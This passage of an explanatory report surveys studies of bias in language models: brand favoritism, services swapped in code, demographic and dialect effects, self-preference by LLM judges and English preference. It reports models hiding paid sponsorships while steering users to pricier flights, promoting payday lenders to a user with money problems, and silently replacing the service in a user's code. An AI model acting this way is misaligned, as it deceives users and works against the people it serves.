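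The main test covered 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the hardest version, correct answers and popular choices had a strong negative correlation at every size, between −0.82 and −0.89 for the Qwen2.5 family. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the bias does not shrink as models grow. But this correlation is weak evidence, because the right answer was always the least popular option, so any wrong choice was a more popular one even if the model had guessed.

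Accuracy is a better measure. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with randomly selected wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones, but stronger models did worse when the wrong options were popular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and the reasoning model o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. Famous names can therefore mislead even capable models, although the results don't show how the effect changes with model size.

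Unlike a request for a drill, a quiz question has a right answer, so the test is only indirect evidence about product recommendations. The drill lists are more direct evidence. The same five brands appeared on every list from all six models, whether the model was a company's largest or a cheaper version.

### Services inserted into code

A programmer may not notice which company's service a model has written into a program, whereas a shopper sees which brand it recommends. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), presented at the language-processing conference ACL, examined which companies' services models choose, using 17,014 programming requests across 30 kinds of application, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. The seven models tested, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen-Plus. Together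 they produced 591,083 usable answers.

The researchers first asked the models for new code and measured how concentrated their choice of providers was, using the Gini index, G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ). In this formula, n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often the models used provider i, counting from the least to the most used. The index is 0 if the models use all providers equally and approaches 1 if they use only one of many. If five providers were used 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times, the index would be 0.65. The median in the study was 0.80.

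For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs used Google's services, and the figure for DeepSeek-V2.5 was 98.6%. For cloud hosting, more than 30% used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft Azure, although Amazon had 32% of the market and Microsoft had 23%.

Market share is an imperfect standard, because the best service for a small program may not be the one that large companies buy most. The requests were also for "open-source services", which makes a commercial cloud an odd choice, so ordinary requests might produce different shares. But neither point explains why the models would treat Amazon and Microsoft so differently. The reason may be that public code examples feature Amazon more often, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

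The researchers also gave the models existing code and asked for a change, such as a bug fix or a translation from Python to Java. In 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2.0%), the model replaced the service in the code with one from another provider. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 did it least often (1.4%). If each request carried a 2% risk, a programmer who made 50 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one replacement.

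During their own work, one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix speech-recognition code that used a service called Dragonfly and was missing some variables. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 Turbo only fixed the bug. In a separate test, 87% of participants did not notice such a replacement and accepted the code.

Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of cases. Gemini favored Google more than most of the other models did, which raises the question of whether models favor their own maker. The models removed Microsoft's services most often. Translating and debugging code led to the most replacements, and some may have been reasonable, because a Python service may not have a Java version.

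Asking the models to be fair made them replace the service in a user's code more often. On a smaller set of requests, about half of which had triggered replacements before, the models replaced the service in about 30% of answers. When the researchers asked for a fair and objective answer, the rate rose for all seven models, reaching 51% for DeepSeek-V2.5. Telling the models to keep the existing service lowered the average to about 10%.

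### Different suggestions for different shoppers

Product recommendations also change with the shopper. For *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2025) asked GPT-4o to imagine recommending ten products to a person of a given race and gender. They collected 15 answers for each of 15 groups and looked for words that were significantly more common in the answers for one group than for another.

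Lists for Black shoppers stood out for hair products, lotion and beard oil. Lists for Asian shoppers featured face creams, green tea and rice, and lists for White shoppers featured headphones, smartwatches and reusable bottles. After the researchers removed words naming a race or gender, a simple classifier could still distinguish the lists for other racial groups from those for White shoppers with 98% accuracy.

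Some of these differences could be useful, since hair products suit different types of hair, but a shopper's race is a poor reason to suggest headphones. The request almost guaranteed a difference, though, because the model had to explain why people in that group would need each product. The study covers only 225 answers from one model, and it shows which stereotypes GPT-4o uses when someone asks it to tailor products to a race. An operator that describes its target customers in the system prompt could cause a similar effect.

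Dialect can change recommendations even when shoppers say nothing about their identity. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models only the names of 100 American and 100 Indian restaurants and asked for the best 20. They wrote the questions in Southern American English, Indian English or a mix of Hindi and English, such as "Bro list me se 20 good restaurants bata do na?"

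Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants out of 20 when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English. With Indian English, the difference was 3.8. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 2 to 2.5 restaurants. For Mistral Small 3.1 it was about 3, but only with Indian English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b picked fewer Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English.

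The researchers also used lists of Walmart products in seven categories. When the user mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B suggested more products for sports, exercise, clothing and the home, and fewer for beauty and personal care. These shifts are better evidence of bias than the restaurant recommendations, because people who mix Hindi and English have no obvious reason to need more sports equipment. A preference for Indian food is a plausible guess, though the user didn't ask the model to make it.

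The questions differed in more than dialect, which weakens the comparison. One of the Southern questions asked for "down-home restaurants", which suggests a particular kind of American cooking, while the Indian English version asked for "proper good restaurants". The study had no version in standard American English, so the Southern wording may have pushed the models toward American restaurants as much as the Indian wording pushed them toward Indian ones.

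### When an operator asks for promotion

No one told the models in these tests what to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt describing a flight-booking site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged the models to favor those airlines but did not strictly require it. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's existing preference for an airline could not explain the results.

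Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but many models still brought up a sponsored flight, often without making clear that it was sponsored. The last column gives averages calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsored flight |
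|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

A model that rarely promotes a sponsor can still be bad at disclosing one. The disclosure figures are less certain than the recommendation figures because they depend on an LLM judge. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When different judges graded the same 1,000 replies in that study, GPT-4o found a hidden sponsorship in 33% and gpt-oss-120b in 5%.

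The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed wealthy. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the rate was 64% for users with a privileged background and 49% for disadvantaged users. For Gemini 3 Pro, the detailed results give 74% and 0%. (The introduction gives 27% for disadvantaged users, which does not match the model's average of 37%.) A user's wealth does not justify recommending a similar flight at twice the price, even though a higher price hurts a rich person less.

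Telling models to put the customer first did not always help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended sponsored flights much less often, even when told to serve only the company.

Users can partly defend themselves by changing how they word a request. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5 9B. The average fell to 1% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first and then the cheapest acceptable flight. The table may have contributed little, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the average to 2.4%.

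Comparing prices helps less when the sponsored product is itself harmful. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and had a user describe money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such lenders or loans in all 200 trials. The researchers counted keywords, so a warning against payday loans would also count as promotion. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise figure.

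### What an outside tester can infer about intent

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It labels the ads, places them below the answers and says they don't influence the answers, according to Chu and Hou. An outsider checking such a claim could measure whether a chatbot favors certain products, but finding out why would be much harder.

Wu and colleagues could attribute the recommendations to sponsorship because they decided which airlines were sponsors in each trial. An outsider usually can't control this. If an assistant keeps recommending the same moisturizer, the brand may have paid for the recommendation, or the brand may be common in the training text. The operator's document collection could also contain a lot of the brand's marketing, even if the two companies have no agreement.

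A tester can narrow down these possibilities. Swapping the brand names on otherwise identical products shows whether the name makes a difference. If the tester knows which model the service uses, they can ask that model the same question through the developer's API to see whether the preference exists without the operator's additions. If only the finished service has the preference, the likely cause is the operator's system prompt, documents or search, though a different version of the model could also be responsible.

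If the bare model has the same preference, training is the likely source. But this doesn't show whether the developer chose the training text to favor the brand. It also doesn't rule out that the operator was paid, because a company can pay to promote a product that the model would have recommended anyway.

Asking the assistant whether a recommendation is sponsored is not a reliable check, because models in the flight tests often left out the sponsorship. A sudden change in recommendations just after an advertising deal would be more suspicious, but a model update on the same day could also cause it. Establishing intent requires the system prompt, the advertising contracts or records of how the developer selected its training data, which outsiders rarely see.

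## Models that favor their own maker and their own writing

Gemini's preference for Google in the coding tests might only reflect the popularity of Google's services. A better test is to change the name that the system prompt gives a model and check whether the model's preferences change too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used this test to look for *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favor its own name, maker or text. The expanded version of the study covers 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries, using eight models from 2025 or earlier.

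### Names, companies and chief executives

In the basic task, a model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war". It writes one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would write its own name after a good word, or the other name after a bad word, about 50% of the time. On the developers' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87 to 98% of the words.

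The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where the figures were 51% and 53%. This is probably because the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT and the API adds no such line. Without it, GPT-4o seems to have no firm information about what it is. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

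The researchers could therefore give a model a name with one sentence in the system prompt. The table shows how often each model then favored its real name over the rival's.

| Model and rival | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

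Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also favored their own names. Giving a model a false name weakened or reversed this preference, even when the name was Kingo, a model the researchers had made up.

The effect extended to companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words under its own name, but for only 10% when told it was a competitor. Chief executives were a partial exception, because existing associations mattered more. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman about 95% of the time under either name. GPT-4o also favored Pichai, 62% of the time as "ChatGPT" and 91% without that name.

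These percentages exaggerate how strong the preference is. The task forces a choice for every word, so a slight but consistent preference can produce a figure near 100%. Lehr and colleagues think the models associate "self" with "good", and both models they tested paired words like "me" with good words when the prompt contained no name. Training text alone could produce that association, since people tend to write favorably about themselves.

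The models might also have been playing the role the prompt gave them. The researchers tested this by telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against role-playing, because such instructions also fail in résumé screening, where the model has no role to play.

### Ratings of candidates and software

A word game has no consequences, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business decisions, with ratings on seven-point scales:

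- **A job candidate.** An applicant for a marketing job praised one AI model and was dismissive of another.
- **Security software.** A proposed product used one model rather than its competitor.
- **A medical chatbot.** A hospital wanted to know how safe a chatbot built on one of the models would be.

The models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned name in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o did so in all 12 and Gemini in eight of 12. Most differences were under a quarter of a point. When named "ChatGPT", GPT-4o gave 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When named "Gemini", it gave them 5.05 and 5.12.

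The gap was largest for patient safety. When GPT-4o's system prompt called it Gemini, it rated the Gemini-based medical chatbot 5.12 and the GPT-based one 4.57. Half a point could decide between two similar products, and only a name in the prompt had changed. An operator could introduce this bias by telling the model what it is, and a tester who used the API without that system prompt might never see it.

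Models seem to show a much smaller bias when asked directly which AI product to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own companies and competitors for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks would justify, and the tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models.

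An average gain of 0.2 positions equals moving up one place in one of every five rankings. This would rarely change the top recommendation unless two products were already close. Benchmarks are an imperfect standard because they leave out things like price, but such omissions would not easily explain why the models of all three companies erred in favor of their own company's products.

### Résumés rewritten by the screening model

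Self-preference can also affect people with no connection to an AI company, if a model favors text it wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 real résumés from before generative AI was in wide use.

1. **Replace the summary.** The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, write new ones from the remaining text. Facts such as jobs and degrees stayed the same.
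2. **Choose the stronger version.** A model compared its own summary with the human one, or with another model's, without labels. It saw only the two summaries.
3. **Calculate the gap.** The researchers subtracted the rate at which the model chose the other summary from the rate at which it chose its own. A gap of 82 percentage points therefore means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time.

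A model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better written, so the researchers tried to control for quality. They set a word range for the new summaries and used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If the model's own text still has an advantage of β in log odds after these adjustments, the adjusted gap is (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1). A β of 2.3 gives a gap of about 82 percentage points.

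After this adjustment, the five larger models favored their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 points, and GPT-4o had the largest gap. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had no such preference. Measures like length and tone can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people judge 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when people had preferred the human one.

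The models preferred their own text to another model's by much less. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama had little preference. None of these gaps was statistically significant when the researchers used the human judgments as the standard, although the sample was small. Most of the 82 points may therefore be a preference for text by language models in general.

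To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Five candidates entered each pool twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's summary were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

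The size of that effect is unclear because the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points. The model's own versions took an average of about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places if the figures are ratios, or 2.6 to 3.5 if they are gaps between selection rates. Real applicants also differ in more than their summaries, so style has less influence on who is selected.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The second was a majority vote among the model and two small Llama models.

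| Model | Gap in favor of its own text (points) | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting reduced the gap more, but two judges that chose at random would also reduce it. A smaller gap doesn't show that the panel was good at finding the better résumé, so an employer would have to check that separately.

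### Cover letters from eleven models

Many applicants now use AI, so a screening model will often compare text from several language models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

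When the models saw both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored applications with letters it had written 0.22 points above its average for the same candidate. The difference was 0.19 points for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models saw only CVs, candidates who fit the job well scored an average of 2.25 points more than moderately suitable ones. A bias of 0.2 points therefore matters mainly when two candidates are nearly equal.

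The models also agreed to some extent on whose letters were best, whether or not they had written the letters themselves. When they saw only the letters, the most favored writer gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. This suggests that the large gaps in the résumé experiment would shrink if the models saw whole résumés instead of just the summaries.

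### Product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries

Sellers and researchers can face the same problem. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five language models choose between two products, papers or films. Each pair was the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The study used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

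The researchers also had people choose without knowing who had written what, to estimate how much of the preference was due to better writing. They counted the models' preference for LLM text as bias only to the extent that it exceeded people's.

| Item | LLM that wrote the text | Language models chose its version | People chose its version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
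| Film | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference is large for products and modest or absent elsewhere. People liked GPT-4's abstracts better than the originals, so some of the models' preference for them may be justified. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. They could also answer "no preference", which makes the two columns harder to compare.

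The models' tendency to pick whichever text came first could have hidden part of their preference for LLM-written text. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of comparisons regardless of content, and picks the LLM's text in 90% of the rest. Averaged over both orders, it picks the LLM's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks like a weak preference. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first product 73% of the time, so the figures for its preference for LLM-written text may be too low.

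Critics suggested that language models may simply communicate more effectively. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in their *Reply to Yu et al* that abstracts are typically written by experts, as product descriptions often are, and that they had compared the models' choices with human choices to address this point. They accept that the comparison should be repeated with a larger and more varied group of people. They also suggest that the models may react to a general "AI style" and treat it as a sign that the product is good. If so, the bias has little to do with a model's own identity, but a seller who writes without AI is still at a disadvantage.

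### Better text, familiar text or recognition

A model might favor its own text because the text is better, because it is familiar, or because the model recognizes it as its own. These causes call for different remedies. For example, hiding the author's name does not remove a preference for familiar text.

A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is better. Having several models judge the same answer can rule this out as the whole explanation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. They measured bias as D = r̄ − r, where r is the rank a model gives its own answer and r̄ is the average rank the other seven give that answer. If the other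 models rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is 1.2.

All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The true bias may be larger, because the seven other judges always included a model from the same developer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models judging images and text often favor related models, as they did in nine of 12 comparisons between Qwen-based models.

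This design can't show whether a model favors its own writing because it recognizes the writing as its own or because it applies the same standard when writing and judging. For example, a model that considers a long list of possible diagnoses thorough would both write such lists and reward them, even with no sign of who wrote them.

**Mistakes that look like bias.** A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and it might then accept any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The study took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, replaced the judge's answer with an inferior one from another model, and measured how much the judge's vote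 changed.

As a judge on the academic test MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance of about 43%, so self-preference accounted for only 19 of the 62 percentage points. Subtracting the same baseline for Llama 3.1 8B reduced its figure from 36% to almost zero. Across nine datasets, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. On subjective tasks, language models decided which answer was worse, so those results depend on other LLM judges.

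Judges may also favor their own writing because it is familiar to them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for the judge to predict, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. To test this, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were all familiar to the judge. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for medical questions, where 1 means no preference. Familiarity can't fully explain the programming result, and the medical ratio is too close to 1 to settle much.

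Pagan and colleagues' study of cover letters suggests a more specific version of this explanation. They trace both self-preference and the general ranking of writers to measurable features, such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement. After accounting for these features, they found little evidence that the evaluators responded to any further "fingerprint".

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognize their own text, and that the better they were at this, the more they favored it. Self-recognition became the standard explanation for self-preference, and Xu and colleagues designed their two remedies around it. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments on news summaries with their control, the effect disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for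 their own inferior summaries than for another model's.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* does find a link between recognition and preference in newer tests. For programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the output as its own. But a judge may also identify a text as its own because the text fits its standards, so the link doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

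*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections. Because the sentences were ready-made, their wording could not reveal which model had picked them. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

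Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average. The overall preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that mostly gave one of two adjacent scores. They take this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation. However, low perplexity comes largely from wording, which their design removes, so familiarity could still matter for ordinary text.

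Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

Other experiments with labels found almost no effect. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put the names of ChatGPT, Claude and other models on the wrong cybersecurity plans, and the average change in a judge's score for a plan carrying its own name was zero. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. The effects may have been small because both experiments used model names. A judge can recognize its own name only if it has information about its identity, which GPT-4o lacked in the API, whereas the label "your own"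 works for any model.

When texts carry no author labels, shared standards of style and ordinary judging errors explain a model's preference for its own writing better than the model recognizing that writing does. Telling a model who wrote a text can add a separate bias, so a system that asks a model to check "your previous answer" may get a more lenient review than one that presents the same text without a source.

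### Who loses

When a language model chooses between texts, it most clearly disadvantages people who write their own. In the product tests, models chose GPT-4's description over a human's nine times out of ten, although most people preferred the human one. Laurito and colleagues compare this disadvantage to a tax, because people may have to pay for an AI model to avoid it.

Applicants who use AI can still be at a disadvantage if they use the wrong model. All nine evaluators in the cover-letter study gave lower scores to letters from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, two small models that people can run for free on a laptop. Weaker writing may explain part of this, but the employer was supposed to be comparing candidates, not the models they used. In the worst combination, strong candidates used a disfavored model and weaker ones used a favored model. About two of 25 strong candidates then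 lost interviews to weaker ones for that reason alone, which hurts the employer as well as the candidates.

Applicants can't easily protect themselves by choosing the right model to write their letters. They rarely know which model the employer uses, and which model's letters score better also depends on the screening process. GPT-4o-mini's letters gained 0.44 points when the evaluators saw only the letter, but lost 0.05 points when they also saw the CV.

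## LLM judges comparing answers in different languages

Researchers rarely have enough people to grade a model's answers in languages such as Yoruba or Telugu, so they often use an LLM judge. The judge may read those languages poorly or prefer answers in English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using questions with known right answers.

The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions in English and in professional translations into 14 other languages. They kept the 11,478 questions whose options contain words in every language, because an option that is only a formula looks the same in all of them. For each question, the judge saw the right option and one wrong one and had to pick the better answer. The seven judges were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen3 models, Aya Expanse 32B (a model built for many languages) and two models trained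 as judges, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus 14B. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the language of the answers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, except to GPT-5.1, which they ran in only one order to save money.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The amount of online text in each language doesn't fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more of it. The accuracy gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects like psychology, business and economics.

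The judges' ranking hardly changed across languages. An operator could therefore use English results to choose among these judges, but not to predict how often the chosen one would be wrong in Swahili.

### English preference

The researchers then paired an answer in English with one in another language, and tested the judges both with the English answer correct and with the other answer correct. A judge's *English preference* is its accuracy when the correct answer is in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language.

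In an invented example, a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Portuguese, so its English preference is 20 percentage points. If the two cases are equally common, the judge picks the English answer 60% of the time (90% in the first case and 30% in the second), while a neutral judge would pick it 50% of the time. The judge's average accuracy of 80% does not show this preference.

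The language of the question can matter too. Let A(q, a) be the accuracy when the question is in language q and the correct answer is in language a, with EN for English and X for the other language. The study separates the two influences like this:

- Answer effect = ½ [(A(EN, EN) − A(EN, X)) + (A(X, EN) − A(X, X))]
- Question effect = ½ [(A(EN, EN) − A(X, EN)) + (A(EN, X) − A(X, X))]

The answer effect is the average of two English preferences, one measured with English questions and one with questions in the other language. Suppose the judge in the example scores 88% and 80% when the question is in Portuguese. Its answer effect is ½ (20 + 8) = 14 points. Its question effect is ½ (2 − 10) = −4 points, so it is slightly more accurate with Portuguese questions.

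The answer effect was mostly positive, so the judges tended to favor English whether or not the English answer was right. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English, but their preferences differed when it was in the other language. In that case, Aya almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and Prometheus 2 varied. The question effect was negative for French and Portuguese with every judge.

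Zhou, Luo and colleagues also conclude that the answer's language matters more than the question's when both answers are in the same language. This result is less certain because the labels in the formulas for those tests appear to be swapped. If the charts follow the printed formulas, the conclusion should be reversed.

The judges preferred English answers even though they were told to ignore language, but every judge was given that instruction, so the study can't show whether it helped. The instruction may also be wrong for a real service, since someone who asks in Yoruba usually wants an answer in Yoruba. The preference may not be for English itself, because a judge that processes Yoruba poorly may choose any English answer that looks plausible.

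A test that allowed ties found no preference for English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, June 2026) gave four judges (GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) good English answers alongside their Chinese translations. The judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they chose, all four picked Chinese more often. Claude Haiku chose the Chinese version 15% of the time and the English one 3%. Forcing a choice, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues did, can turn a slight leaning into a visible preference. Chinese is also one of the best-supported languages after English, so the result is weak evidence about less-supported languages such as Yoruba.

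The same four judges were still less reliable outside English. Yin had them compare a better and a worse answer to each of 419 requests, first in English and then in Chinese. Between 11% and 14% of the verdicts changed. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 71.7%. About 10% of its verdicts stopped being right and about 4% became right, for a total of 14.1%. GPT-4.1 Mini also did the translation, which could have altered some answers, but removing 19 suspicious items barely lowered the rates of change.

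### How much perplexity explains

Judges tend to favor text with low perplexity, and English is the most familiar language to most models, so English preference could be the same bias under another name. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this by fitting two regression models to the judges' choices:

1. **Perplexity only:** y = α₀ + α₁Δ
2. **Perplexity and language:** y = β₀ + β₁Δ + Σ γₙ · 1(language = n)

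Here y measures how strongly the judge prefers the first answer, as the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible choices. Δ is the difference in log perplexity between the answers. The term 1(language = n) is 1 if the comparison involves language n and 0 otherwise, so γₙ is the extra advantage or penalty associated with that language. If language affected the judge's preference only through perplexity, every γₙ would be zero and the second model would fit no better than the first.

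R² measures a model's fit as the share of the variation in y that it explains. If perplexity alone explained 12% and perplexity and language together explained 20%, language would add 8 percentage points. An F-test checks whether such a gain could be due to chance. It divides the gain per added language term by the unexplained variation per remaining data point. With thousands of comparisons, even a trivial gain passes this test, so the size of the gain is more informative.

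When M-Prometheus chose between English and Chinese answers, its preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with perplexity, so perplexity alone explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding language as a predictor improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. The judge's preference for Yoruba answers was lower than their perplexity would predict.

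The researchers had GPT-4.1 reword each answer in the judge's own style before measuring perplexity, and they could not check all the results by hand. Any errors in the rewording would make perplexity look less important than it is and exaggerate the role of language.

Perplexity is also an average per token, which may be a poor measure of how unfamiliar a language is. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured how surprising the same texts were to several models in 23 languages. The total surprise for a text varied by a factor of 2.6, but the average per token hardly varied, because tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces. So although the regression shows that perplexity explains only part of the preference, familiarity in a broader sense could explain more.

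### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

When judges score one text at a time, the bias can run in the opposite direction. Zhou, Resck and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked four LLM judges, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to score human-translated requests and answers in 23 languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Average scores for the same content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

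Four reward models showed a similar pattern, scoring English lowest of all. Languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to get higher scores (rank correlation −0.81). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 32B, also scored lower-resource languages more leniently.

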